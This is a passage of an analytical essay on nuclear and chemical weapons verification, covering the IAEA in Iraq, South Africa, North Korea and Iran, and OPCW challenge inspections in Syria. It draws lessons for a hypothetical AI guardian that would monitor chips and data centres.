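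Environmental sampling is probably the most important technical addition. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths, and laboratories analyse the microscopic particles they pick up. Enriched uranium has a different mix of atoms from natural uranium, so a few particles can show that somebody enriched uranium in a room even after the machines are gone. Baute called sampling one of the most effective tools in nuclear verification, and the inspectors in Iraq had helped to prove that it works.

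Finally, the agency changed how it reaches a conclusion. It used to assess each facility separately. It now works out how a particular state could obtain enough material for a bomb, such as by taking used fuel from a declared reactor and extracting the plutonium at a hidden plant. It then plans its checks around those routes, using satellite images, trade data and published research as well as inspections. If it finds no sign of diversion or of undeclared work anywhere in the state, it can draw the "broader conclusion" that all the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It first drew this conclusion in 1999, for one state.

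Baute argued that with these powers inspectors would have prevented most of the secret work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. That seems right, since the whole site would have been on Iraq's list and open to inspectors at short notice. He was also fairly confident that published sources and information from other governments would have revealed more of Iraq's intentions. This is harder to judge, because Tarmiya was a separate site with a plausible cover story, and someone would first have had to suspect it. Iraq could also have responded to the Protocol by moving its research out of Tuwaitha, or by refusing to sign.

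### Who accepts it, and what it can find

In 2023, 136 states had a Protocol, and the IAEA could draw the broader conclusion for little more than half of them. In a slightly earlier count, Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament project, listed 45 states, including Brazil and Egypt, that had a comprehensive agreement but no Protocol in force. For these states the IAEA concluded only that declared material remained in peaceful activities, about as much as it could have concluded for Iraq in the 1980s.

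Other countries accept much less inspection. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that inspectors check selected facilities in China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States under voluntary agreements, and only specified items in India, Israel and Pakistan. So the widest inspections apply mainly to states that have promised not to have nuclear weapons and then volunteered for extra scrutiny.

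Even in those states, the Protocol cannot guarantee that inspectors will find a hidden plant. Lyman cites the IAEA's own director of safeguards admitting this. Air sampling over wide areas could help, but the Washington Institute's analysis puts its range at about 30 km for small enrichment activities, depending on the weather. At that range, one sampling station would cover around 2,800 square kilometres, and a country the size of Iran would need more than 580 of them.

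Once the IAEA reaches the "broader conclusion" that a state has no undeclared nuclear facilities, it can reduce inspections at certain declared ones, reasoning that stolen fuel is of little use without a secret plant to process it. Lyman objected that the agency risked neglecting basic accountancy, when it was already hard to detect the loss of a bomb's worth of plutonium at large plants. If the broader conclusion is wrong, a state that has such a secret plant gets fewer checks on its declared material. But the agency's budget is limited, and recounting fuel in well-understood reactors leaves inspectors less time to look for undeclared sites like Tarmiya.

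### South Africa opens its books

The IAEA has had more success checking that declarations are complete where a state wanted it to succeed. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret, using highly enriched uranium from a pilot plant near Pretoria. It dismantled them before joining the NPT in July 1991. When it declared its nuclear material that autumn, it did not mention the weapons, and President F. W. de Klerk revealed them only in March 1993.

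Inspectors could measure the enriched uranium that South Africa presented, but they also needed to know whether it had kept any back. They went through years of operating and accounting records from the enrichment plant to estimate how much it could have produced, and compared the result with the declared stock. This is possible in principle because the uranium-235 that enters an enrichment plant must leave in either the product or the waste. Officials also opened former weapons sites, made staff available for interviews, and let inspectors see the shafts South Africa had drilled in the Kalahari Desert for nuclear tests. The agency found no sign that the declared inventory was incomplete or that any part of the weapons programme survived.

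This was a judgement that the records, the stocks and people's accounts were consistent. Measurement errors occur at any large plant, so no audit could have shown that every kilogram was present. It helped that South Africa's government had political reasons to be believed and that there were records to audit. It would be unwise to treat the case as a standard procedure. Kelley (2023) points out that the weapons-related inspections in South Africa, Iraq and Libya were not normal inspections in the legal sense, and that the public can readily find only very high-level summaries of them.

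### A guardian with a perfect inventory

An AI guardian could probably keep better accounts than the IAEA. Chips are separate objects, more like fuel rods than plutonium in a pipe, so if a data centre declares 100,000 chips, none should be missing. A guardian that could read serial numbers through permanently installed equipment might be able to check this every hour.

But the guardian also has to know what the chips are doing, and computing is harder to count. Suppose it can reconcile a data centre's declared work with its actual work to within 1%. At a site with 100,000 chips, that leaves room for the equivalent of 1,000 chips running a forbidden project all year. Whether this matters depends on how much computing a dangerous AI requires. Physics fixes roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs, so the IAEA has been able to keep its significant quantity at 8 kg for decades. The computing needed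 for a dangerous AI could fall whenever somebody finds a more efficient way to train one. A guardian would therefore have to keep lowering its significant quantity, and an error that was tolerable one year could be large enough to hide a rival AI project the next.

Better accounts would not help with the case that defeated the IAEA. Before 1991, good results from the declared parts of Tuwaitha were almost equally likely whether or not Iraq had a weapons programme, so they were very weak evidence that it had none. A guardian that found every chip in place at ten declared data centres would learn just as little about an undeclared eleventh. Letting the size of the declaration decide where to look, as the 1972 formula largely did, would be a mistake, because a state that declared one small data centre would then attract the least attention.

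The Additional Protocol suggests measures a guardian could take without watching everyone. The guardian could require a description of every building on a declared site, including those not meant to hold chips. It could collect sales records for chips and cooling equipment, and require developers to keep operating records from the beginning to make a later audit like South Africa's possible. An unexplained electricity supply, like the one at Tarmiya, would be a reason to visit.

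Inspectors can find uranium particles shed by a calutron even after the machine has gone. This is one of the best tools in nuclear inspection, and it has no obvious counterpart for AI, because a training run need not leave any physical residue. Once somebody had removed the chips and wiped the disks, the guardian would have to rely more on purchase records, power bills and what people were willing to tell it. Using these sources means collecting information about people and places that are not on any list, so the published rules would have to limit that collection as carefully as they limit the inspections.

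## North Korea and Iran: discrepancies found, access refused

Laboratory analysis exposed North Korea's false declaration within months of the first inspections in 1992, whereas Iraq's secret programme came to light only after a war. Detection worked about as well as anyone could have hoped, but North Korea still tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. In Iran, inspectors also found signs of undeclared work and then spent years asking for explanations and access.

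### Ninety grams of plutonium

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. The following month it declared a small reactor at Yongbyon and a "radiochemical laboratory" that was really a plant for extracting plutonium from used fuel. It said it had extracted plutonium only once, in 1990, from damaged fuel rods, and had obtained about 90 grams, roughly 1% of a significant quantity.

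Inspectors wiped surfaces in the plant and took samples of the plutonium and of the waste. The samples contradicted the declaration in two ways.

One discrepancy was the date of extraction. Plutonium from a reactor includes some plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium-241 about every 14 years. Extraction removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows when a batch was extracted. If North Korea had extracted all its plutonium in 1990, about 9% of the plutonium-241 in every sample should have decayed by 1992. The figure would be nearly 14% for a batch extracted in 1989 and about 5% for one extracted in 1991. The samples indicated several batches, extracted over about three years.

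The other was the mixture of isotopes, the different forms of plutonium. This depends on how long the fuel spent in the reactor, so plutonium and waste from the same batch should match. The inspectors' samples did not, so there had to be more plutonium and waste that they had not seen.

Neither test could show how much was missing. Hans Blix, then the IAEA's director general, said it might be grams or kilograms. American intelligence agencies thought North Korea might have enough for one or two bombs.

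### The special inspection that never took place

The missing waste would have helped establish the amount, because its volume and composition depend on how much fuel the plant had processed. American satellite photographs showed two places near the plant that looked like waste stores. North Korea had covered part of the evidence with soil and trees, and it said both places were military sites unconnected to its nuclear programme.

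In February 1993 Blix asked for a special inspection of the two sites, the first the agency had ever demanded against a state's wishes. The agency's Board looked at the photographs, backed the request and gave North Korea a month to comply. North Korea objected that the agency was acting on intelligence from a hostile government. The photographs did come from such a government, but the agency had produced the chemical evidence itself.

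North Korea did not admit the inspectors. On 12 March it announced that it would leave the NPT, which requires three months' notice. On 1 April the Board reported North Korea to the UN Security Council. The Council asked it to reconsider but threatened no penalty. China, which could veto sanctions, opposed them. North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect, and afterwards let inspectors do only limited work.

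North Korea then destroyed much of the remaining evidence. In the spring of 1994 it began unloading some 8,000 fuel rods from the reactor. Inspectors wanted to set aside selected rods and measure them, because each rod's condition and position in the reactor would have shown whether the fuel was original or had replaced an earlier load. North Korea refused, and removed the rods in a way that mixed up their positions. Blix told the United Nations that the agency could no longer establish with confidence whether North Korea had diverted material in the past.

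The United States considered bombing Yongbyon and then negotiated. Under an October 1994 agreement, North Korea froze its reactor and its extraction plant in return for fuel oil and a promise of two modern power reactors. Inspectors stayed to monitor the freeze. But North Korea did not have to open the two suspected waste sites until much of the first new reactor was complete, and the builders never got that far.

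The agreement did keep the Yongbyon reactor idle for about eight years, which the Security Council had not managed to do. The agreement collapsed after the United States accused North Korea in 2002 of enriching uranium in secret. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, left the NPT the next month and extracted plutonium from the stored rods. It tested a bomb on 9 October 2006. Five days later the Security Council imposed broad sanctions, more than 13 years after the Board had reported the breach.

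### Iran from 2002 to June 2025

In August 2002 an exiled Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building a large enrichment plant at Natanz. The construction was not clearly a violation, because the old 180-day rule on reporting new plants still applied to Iran. But inspectors found that Iran had failed to report earlier imports of uranium and experiments with it. In 2003 Iran agreed to report new plants as soon as it decided to build them. It also applied the Additional Protocol from that December until February 2006, but never ratified it.

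In 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain and the United States to limit its enrichment in exchange for relief from sanctions. The deal also set a deadline for resolving disputes over access, the lack of which North Korea had exploited. If the IAEA suspected undeclared work and Iran would not admit its inspectors, the two had 14 days to settle the matter. A commission of eight members (Iran, the six powers and the European Union) then had seven days to decide what Iran must do, and Iran had three days to do it. Five votes were enough for a decision, so Iran, Russia and China could not block one even if they voted together.

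Critics said that 24 days would give Iran time to clear out a small workshop. Supporters replied that uranium particles are very hard to clean up. No dispute reached the vote, so there is no good evidence of how Iran would have behaved when the time ran out.

The United States left the nuclear deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits the next year. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the rule on early notice of new nuclear plants. It also closed its centrifuge workshops to inspectors. The IAEA's cameras kept recording for a while, but Iran held on to the footage, and in June 2022 it removed 27 of the cameras. The agency's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) therefore gives no figure for how many centrifuges Iran now has.

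The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran* describes an investigation the agency began in 2018 into traces of uranium at places Iran had never declared. By June 2024 Iran had still not explained the traces at two of them, Turquzabad and Varamin, and the Board censured it.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement because it had failed since 2019 to co-operate over undeclared material and activities. The Board also found that the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted.

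### The plant with no address

On the same day, Iran told the IAEA that it had another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. The agency asked for immediate access and Iran agreed. Inspectors would make the usual checks of a new plant's design documents and building. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the inspection was planned for 13 June.

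Israel began bombing Iran that day. The agency cancelled the inspection, stopped all its work in the country and withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month. The United States bombed three nuclear facilities on 22 June. Israel and the United States destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that inspectors knew were operating.

Nobody has inspected the Isfahan plant since. Diplomats told Reuters they believed the plant was in a network of tunnels at Isfahan that was among the targets, but a senior diplomat said its location remained unknown. The IAEA does not know whether the plant contains nuclear material or was ever finished. In February 2026 Iran told the agency that attackers had hit the plant, but did not say what had been inside.

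On 18 February the agency offered a smaller first step: inspectors could examine the plans at another location, such as the headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organisation in Tehran, and visit the plant afterwards. They could then have started work without entering bombed tunnels. Iran had not accepted the offer when the United States and Israel attacked again ten days later.

The plant is on the IAEA's list of 22 declared Iranian facilities, but Iran gave only its name and city, which is hardly more useful than no declaration. If Iran had followed the early-notice rule, inspectors might have had the drawings, and probably the address, well before the bombing began.

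### A stock that nobody has counted

The IAEA estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of this, and the agency estimated the rest from production records and what Iran had told it. If all of it was at 60%, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235. That is more than ten significant quantities, enough for ten bombs if enriched further to about 90%.

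The agency aims to check such material every month. By November 2026 it had not done so for 17 months and could not say how much of the material was left or where it was. Satellite photographs had shown regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored some of the uranium, but they could not show what the vehicles were carrying.

Without continuity of knowledge, inspectors cannot independently explain a shortfall. If they return and find 400 kg, the missing 41 kg might be under rubble, it might have leaked from a crushed container, or someone might have taken it. That amount would be almost enough for one bomb. Inspectors could count what is there now, but to explain the difference they would need records from the period when they were absent, which Iran would have written.

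Inspectors had regained some access after the first war. By February 2026 they had visited all but one of the 13 undamaged facilities, the exception being a power station in early construction. Iran and the agency had agreed on procedures in Cairo in September 2025. But Britain, France and Germany had already triggered the return of UN sanctions, which took effect on 28 September, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. On 20 November the Board passed a resolution demanding full co-operation, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day.

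The renewed war, which began on 28 February 2026, deprived inspectors of most of the access they had regained. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) records only one inspection between then and early June, at Bushehr, a working power station whose purpose has never been much in doubt. Inspectors returned to Bushehr in September but had seen no other facility by mid-November, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

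An interim deal between the United States and Iran in June 2026 briefly seemed to offer a way to resume inspections. ABC News' *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's sites* (2026) reported that inspections were a key part of the deal. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said that the deal required access, while Tehran insisted that the key sites would stay closed until there was a final agreement. Iran says the United States broke the deal three weeks after signing it and resumed its attacks.

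### Two accounts of who is to blame

Western governments say that Iran could let inspectors in but refuses to. In the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), Britain, France, Germany and the United States said that no technical or nuclear safety reason now prevented inspectors from entering the damaged sites. They also said that a state may not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. The Reuters journalist Francois Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the same four countries accused Iran of "stonewalling" at the Board's November meeting.

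Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, answered that access was materially impossible. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Najafi (2026) argued that the agency had stopped work first, for the safety of its staff, and that the loss of continuity of knowledge resulted directly from an unlawful war. He cited the rules of treaty law that excuse a state when unforeseen events make performance impossible or radically change the circumstances. He added that the agency had never reported the diversion of "even one gram" of Iranian nuclear material.

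Part of Iran's case is strong. On 3 February 2026 Grossi told Iran that it could not make its co-operation conditional on the removal of "perceived threats", and 25 days later those threats turned out to be real. One of the four governments demanding access had also bombed the sites, and in their September statement the four refer to "safety concerns" without saying who caused them.

But the claim of impossibility does not cover everything Iran has withheld. Iran could have met inspectors in Tehran and shown them the plans of the Isfahan plant. It closed its centrifuge workshops to inspectors more than four years before the first attack, and the unexplained uranium traces are older still. The "one gram" argument is also based on the wrong test, since the Board may act when inspectors cannot rule out diversion. The war explains why the inspectors left and much of the difficulty of bringing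 them back, but not why they knew so little about Isfahan on 12 June 2025.

Iran makes two further complaints. The first, reported by The Jerusalem Post, is that the Board's finding gave Israel a pretext for its attack the next day. The second is that data from inspections helped the attackers choose their targets. Iranian officials have made similar accusations for years, including after the killing in 2012 of a nuclear scientist who, they said, had recently met inspectors.

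Nobody has publicly proved that the IAEA passed on secrets in Iran, although spies did exploit inspections in Iraq in the 1990s. An attacker might not have needed a leak, because the agency's reports, which the Board makes public, list Iran's declared facilities by name and location and state how much enriched uranium the country has. Israel and the United States surely had their own intelligence too. Even so, eight of the facilities the IAEA considers damaged in June 2025 were on its list of declared sites, and Iran says the Isfahan plant was also hit. Strikes on declared sites are bound to affect how other governments think about making a full declaration.

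The IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, almost 15 months after finding it non-compliant. The agency's statute obliges the Board to report non-compliance, but the Board put this off in June 2025 and again that September to give Iran more time, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). Murphy's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) put the vote at 23 to three, with eight abstentions, and judged that the Council was unlikely to do much, because Russia and China can veto any action.

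### Iklé's question

The American strategist Fred Iklé described this problem in a 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, *After Detection—What?* Governments were then working hard on the technical side of arms control, such as telling a nuclear test from an earthquake. Iklé argued that a government thinking of cheating would also consider how others would respond if they caught it, and that better instruments would not deter it if it expected them to do little.

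Iklé gave several reasons to expect little response to a detected violation. The evidence may be ambiguous, or may come from sources that a government wants to keep secret. The violator can deny everything or accuse its accusers. Governments that favoured the treaty may be reluctant to admit that it has failed, especially if the remedy is expensive or might lead to war. Iklé did not think that world opinion would make up for this. Most of these difficulties arose in North Korea, Iran or both.

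The chance of punishment depends heavily on how governments respond to a violation. Suppose inspectors have a 90% chance of catching a violation, and governments have a 10% chance of doing anything serious about one that is caught. The violator then faces a 9% chance of punishment. Perfect inspectors would raise that to 10%, whereas governments that acted half the time would raise it to 45%.

An AI guardian would probably be much better than the IAEA at detection, which was already working. It might also be better at responding, because nobody could veto it and it would not need to assemble a coalition. But if a guardian has overwhelming force and the only penalty anyone can foresee is the destruction of a data centre, a state that has made a clerical mistake has a strong reason to hide it.

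A graded response, fixed in advance, would help with this. Suppose that electricity records point to an eleventh data centre in a state that has declared ten, and the state refuses a visit. Under the published rules, the state might have two days to explain before new chip deliveries to the whole country stop. After a few more days, the guardian might cut the building's power. It would use force against the building only if that failed, and never because of a late form or a wrong serial number.

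The timetable would have to be much shorter than the 24 days in the Iran deal, since a project close to completing a dangerous AI could finish before the dispute was settled. The rules could therefore require the state to switch off the disputed machines as soon as the guardian asks for access, and to leave them off until the dispute is over. North Korea used the months of argument in 1994 to unload its reactor, and a shutdown would keep a violator from using a delay the same way. An innocent operator would lose only some computing time, for which the guardian could pay compensation.

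Continuity of knowledge would also be harder to recover for AI. If uranium disappears during a gap in inspection, a later count can at least reveal the loss. But a trained AI model is a file, so someone could copy it during an hour without cameras and leave the original in place, and no later inventory would reveal the copying.

A response fixed in advance can still go wrong. The 2015 deal with Iran included one, which Britain, France and Germany used in 2025. Once a party complained, UN sanctions returned after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not block their return. The mechanism worked as intended, in that nobody managed to stop it, but Russia and China refused to recognise the result, and Iran responded by cooperating less with inspectors. A guardian would not need Russia's approval, but it would need to restore chip deliveries or power as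 soon as the state admits inspectors. Otherwise, a state that has already been penalised has little to gain from admitting them.

Iran declared a new plant at Isfahan and agreed to an inspection, but Israel attacked Iran before the inspectors arrived. The declaration did not cause the attack, since a campaign on that scale takes far longer than a day to prepare. Even so, the sequence of events could discourage other governments from declaring sites, and many such cases would weaken a regime that depends on declarations.

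Protection for states that declare their sites would have to cover late declarations, because a state that has been hiding something needs a safe way to stop. A site declared before the guardian discovers it might be exempt from force while inspection proceeds, even if the guardian eventually closes it. The guardian would also have to keep the list of sites from rival governments and treat an attack on a declared site as a serious violation in itself. The IAEA's member states have resolved that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities break international law, and Grossi reminded the Board of those resolutions on the day the bombing began. The agency could not enforce them, but a guardian might be able to.

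An AI guardian could not so easily protect anyone from itself. The IAEA has no bombers, so an Iranian official who gave an inspector an address had to worry that it might reach a country that has them. A state that told a guardian where its data centres were would be giving their addresses directly to the party most able to destroy them, and would want to know beforehand exactly what would lead the guardian to do so.

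## Chemical weapons: challenge inspections and Syria's false declaration

The IAEA had to ask North Korea for a special inspection, and it refused. By contrast, under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and bans all chemical weapons, any member can demand that inspectors visit any place in another member's territory, declared or not, and the other member has no right to keep them out. The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

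No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection, even of Syria. Syria joined in 2013, declared only part of its weapons programme and continued to attack its own towns with nerve agent and chlorine.

### From request to report

Article IX of the Convention (*Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*) creates the right to a challenge inspection, and Part X of its Verification Annex (*Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*) sets the timetable. Both texts are on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site.

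Suppose a government suspects that a pesticide factory in a neighbouring country is secretly making nerve agent. It sends a request to the OPCW's director-general and Executive Council, which has 41 member states. The request must describe the suspected violation, the information behind the suspicion, the size and type of site, and the place where the inspectors will enter the country. The director-general must acknowledge the request within an hour. The accusing government can withhold the exact location until shortly before the neighbour has to receive it, which leaves less time for a leak.

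The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and can do so only if three quarters of all its members, or 31 of the 41, consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. This is a strong form of the "red light" rule, because the accused needs 31 votes to block the inspection and an abstention has the same effect as a vote to let it proceed.

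The host learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors land. No citizen of either country may be on the team, though the accuser may send an observer if the host agrees. If the host uses every delay that the rules allow at an undeclared site, the visit proceeds like this:

| Hours after the inspectors land | Latest permitted step |
| --- | --- |
| 12 | The host starts recording the vehicles that leave the site |
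| 24 | The host accepts the boundary the accuser asked for, or proposes another |
| 36 | The host brings the inspectors to the boundary |
| 108 | The inspectors go inside |
| 192 | The inspectors leave, after 84 hours, unless the host agrees to an extension |

Most of the delay comes from bargaining over the boundary, which the treaty calls the perimeter. The accuser draws it first, at least 10 metres outside any building. The host may propose a different line, but it must enclose the whole of the accuser's, so the host cannot exclude a building the accuser included. The host mainly gains time, because the two sides can argue for up to 72 hours after the inspectors reach the site. If they still disagree, the host's line is used.

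Inspectors can work while they negotiate access with the inspected state. Once they reach the site boundary, they may photograph traffic, check departing vehicles, and take air and soil samples from a strip up to 50 metres wide outside the boundary. They may not search private cars or people leaving the site.

A guilty host benefits most from the first day. It gets at least 12 hours' notice and another 12 before it must start logging vehicles, so for a full day nobody has to record what leaves the factory. The host may then keep the log itself for up to another day. The timetable is also slower for undeclared sites, where speed matters more. At most declared plants, inspectors must be at the boundary within 24 hours and inside about three hours later, but the host can keep them out of an undeclared site for four and a half days.

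The inspectors send the director-general a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to their office. The host sees a draft of the final report within 20 days of the inspection and can ask for the removal of secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The final report is due within 30 days, goes to every member, and must describe how much access the host gave. The Council then considers whether the host broke the Convention and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If the accuser did, it may have to pay part of the inspection's cost.

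### What the host may hide

Inside the boundary, the inspectors and the host negotiate the details of managed access. In exceptional cases, the host may admit only individual inspectors to part of the site. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it has covered or closed off is unrelated to the suspicion.

In the pesticide factory, the host might cover one large vessel because its design is a trade secret. The inspectors need to know whether the vessel has held nerve agent, which they can learn without knowing how the vessel works. The host could lift part of the cover to show that nothing else is underneath, and let the inspectors wipe a valve. It can also insist that the analysis report only whether the wipe contains chemicals on the Convention's lists or their breakdown products. A negative result would help answer the accusation without revealing the pesticide's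 recipe.

A test limited to listed chemicals will miss an unlisted weapon. The Novichok nerve agents were not on the lists in 2018, when one of them poisoned several people in and around Salisbury, England. Members added them in 2020.

The host can also offer the inspectors a random choice of rooms. Suppose the factory has an office block with 40 rooms and the inspectors may pick eight. If all the evidence is in one room, they have a 20% chance of picking it. If the illegal work takes up five rooms, they have about a 69% chance of picking at least one, and the host would have to clear all five to be safe because it can't predict their choice. Random choice therefore works quite well for detecting a production line that fills several rooms, but badly for finding a single filing cabinet.

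### A right that nobody has used

Gade (2013), a former chief inspector at the OPCW, thought the challenge inspection was the most significant feature of the Convention. Members have often accused one another of breaking the treaty, as Cuba did over the American base at Guantanamo Bay. But *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), a legal article, still described a request as uncharted territory. In July 2025 the agenda of the OPCW's Council included a report on the OPCW's readiness to carry out a challenge inspection (OPCW, 2025). The OPCW's later reports on Syria describe visits under other mandates.

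One likely reason is fear that the inspectors will find nothing. Every member would then receive a report that the accused government could cite for years, even if it had removed the evidence by lorry on the first night. A government may also worry about exposing its intelligence sources, because it has to supply "all appropriate information" behind its suspicion and the site's coordinates, if possible to the nearest second, which is about 30 metres on the ground. An official in the accused country could learn a good deal from such a request about who had supplied the information.

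These two fears make each other worse. A government that protects its sources by holding back its best information, or by naming a site it knows less about, makes inspectors less likely to find a violation.

Fear of retaliation is a third possible reason, since the accused can ask for an inspection in return, perhaps of a military laboratory. Managed access reduces the harm from such a visit but does not remove it. This would explain caution between large military powers better than caution towards Syria, whose government had few unused ways to embarrass the United States.

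Governments also have gentler options, and under Article IX they should try these first whenever possible. A member can ask another for an explanation, which is due within 10 days. It can put the question through the Council, ask for a group of experts to study the answer, and call for a special session of all the members if it still has doubts after 60 days. Two members can also agree on a visit. None of this requires a formal accusation, and an innocent state can settle the matter with little trouble, but a guilty state can prolong the process for years while answering every request on time.

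The American-led air strikes of April 2018 help test these explanations. A week after a chemical attack on the town of Douma, the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites that they connected with Syria's chemical weapons. The 2019 article argued that they should have requested a challenge inspection instead, and it questioned the choice of one of the targets. Concern for intelligence sources can hardly have been decisive, because bombing a building also reveals that someone suspected it. The risk that an inspection would find nothing was more serious. OPCW inspectors had visited one of the targets, the Barzah research centre in Damascus, in November 2017 and had reported nothing that broke the Convention. Bombing the centre left much less evidence, of either a violation or compliance, for another inspection to find.

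A defender of the system can reply that the power to demand a challenge inspection may still deter cheating even if nobody uses it. Because inspectors could demand access to undeclared buildings, a government that hides a nerve agent factory in one has to be able to clear it in about a day. That is awkward for a large plant and encourages the government to keep the work small. Perhaps nobody has asked for an inspection partly because there has been less to find.

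This is plausible but almost impossible to check, because the power to request an inspection would go unused whether it deterred everyone or nobody. The deterrent failed in at least one country. It also depends on states believing that somebody will eventually request an inspection. The OPCW can train its inspectors and report that they are ready, but after 29 years without a request, a cheating state has good reason to think that no other state is ready to make one.

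### What Syria declared

In August 2013 rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, a district outside Damascus. The United States threatened to bomb the government of Bashar al-Assad. In September Syria joined the Convention and admitted to having chemical weapons, at 26 locations according to the Associated Press (2026). It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals.

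In 2014, during Syria's civil war, ships carried the declared chemicals out of the country, and other states destroyed them. Inspectors later verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared. The strongest argument for having accepted the false declaration is that this process took a large amount of poison away from a government that had strong reasons to use it.

The inspectors soon doubted that Syria's declaration was complete. From 2014, a special OPCW team checked it against samples, documents and interviews, and recorded the discrepancies. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports 26, of which Syria and the inspectors had resolved seven. The other 19 concerned potentially large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria had either not declared or not let anyone verify.

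Sarin attacks in 2017 provided stronger evidence that Syria's declaration was false. Sarin killed people in Khan Shaykhun that April. In April 2020, OPCW investigators concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had attacked another town, Ltamenah, three times in March 2017, twice with sarin. As al-bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) pointed out, the declared stock was gone before these attacks, so the government had either kept some sarin or begun making it again. HSToday reported that the OPCW's Council concluded in July 2020 that the attacks meant Syria had not declared and destroyed everything.

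The Council gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and stored the weapons used at Ltamenah, declare whatever it still had, and settle the open questions about its list. Syria did none of these things. In April 2021 the members suspended its right to vote in the organisation. Syria had by then been a member for more than seven years, and it kept the weapons even after losing its vote.

### What the inspectors found in 2026

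Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government of Ahmed al-Sharaa promised to help the OPCW. The OPCW now had information about more than 100 locations that might have been involved in chemical weapons work, in addition to the 26 that Syria had declared.

Even with a willing host, the work was slow. Inspectors began site visits in March 2025 and had been to just over 20 locations by May 2026. At that pace, the rest would take about six more years. They found a chemical warfare agent in decaying, buried barrels. In January 2026 they went to a site near Aleppo where Syria had reported 75 undeclared cylinders, but the cylinders had disappeared. The army opened an investigation. The inspectors had to leave in March because of the war between Iran, Israel and the United States, and resumed their visits after security improved.

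In early May a team visited several undeclared locations near the northern coast and in central Syria. It found dozens of aerial bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* quotes a statement by Fernando Arias, then the OPCW's director-general, that the find confirmed what his staff had been reporting since 2014. Syria's ambassador told the UN Security Council that his government had by then arranged 32 visits by inspectors and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

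In June, Syria corrected its declaration by adding a production facility, a chemical used in making nerve agents, empty munitions, and two storage sites for the newly found items, according to the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), a transcript of a Security Council meeting. In July the OPCW's Council restored Syria's rights, and in August inspectors watched the destruction of 42 bombs, the first destruction of chemical munitions they had verified in Syria since 2014. In early November they identified what they believe is equipment for making or using chemical weapons, according to Ibrahim's *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (2026). Later that month Syria destroyed a first chemical missile, according to Shatta's *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques* (2026).

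The list is probably still incomplete. The bombs destroyed in August were "category three" weapons, meaning unfilled munitions and related equipment (Al-Monitor, *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons*, 2026), so they do not account for the large quantities of agent that worried the inspectors. Syria's own ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, doubted that a completely accurate declaration would ever be possible. He told Flatoff that Israeli air strikes had made the search harder (*New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, 2026).

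The members restored Syria's rights anyway. The 2021 decision had required Syria to meet every demand first, but in November 2025 the members allowed the Council to take progress into account. That seems sensible, because a new government that inherits a false declaration may never be able to correct it fully, and it would have little reason to keep looking if only a full correction counted.

Russia told the Security Council in September that the case could have ended much earlier if the OPCW had not dragged it out for political reasons. The bombs are fairly good evidence against this claim. If the inspectors had accepted Assad's list to close the case, they would have certified a false declaration.

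### Knowing that something is missing

For more than ten years the inspectors knew that Syria's declaration was incomplete, and they said so every month, but they could not show where the rest was until the government changed. A discrepancy in a sample or a ledger is evidence of missing weapons, but it rarely shows where they are.

A single challenge inspection in Syria would probably have produced a clean report for Assad. A request has to name a site, so it can help inspectors find out what is in a particular building but not which building to look in. In Syria they had more than 100 possible locations and no good reason to prefer one.

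Some governments may have known more than the inspectors. Flatoff reports that Israel bombed known stocks of Syrian chemical weapons after Assad fell, so it presumably had some idea where they were, although it may have learned this late. Israel signed the Convention but never ratified it, so it could not request an inspection. It could have given the coordinates to a country that could, at the risk of exposing its sources. If a government did have good coordinates during those years, the failure to request a challenge inspection was a missed opportunity.

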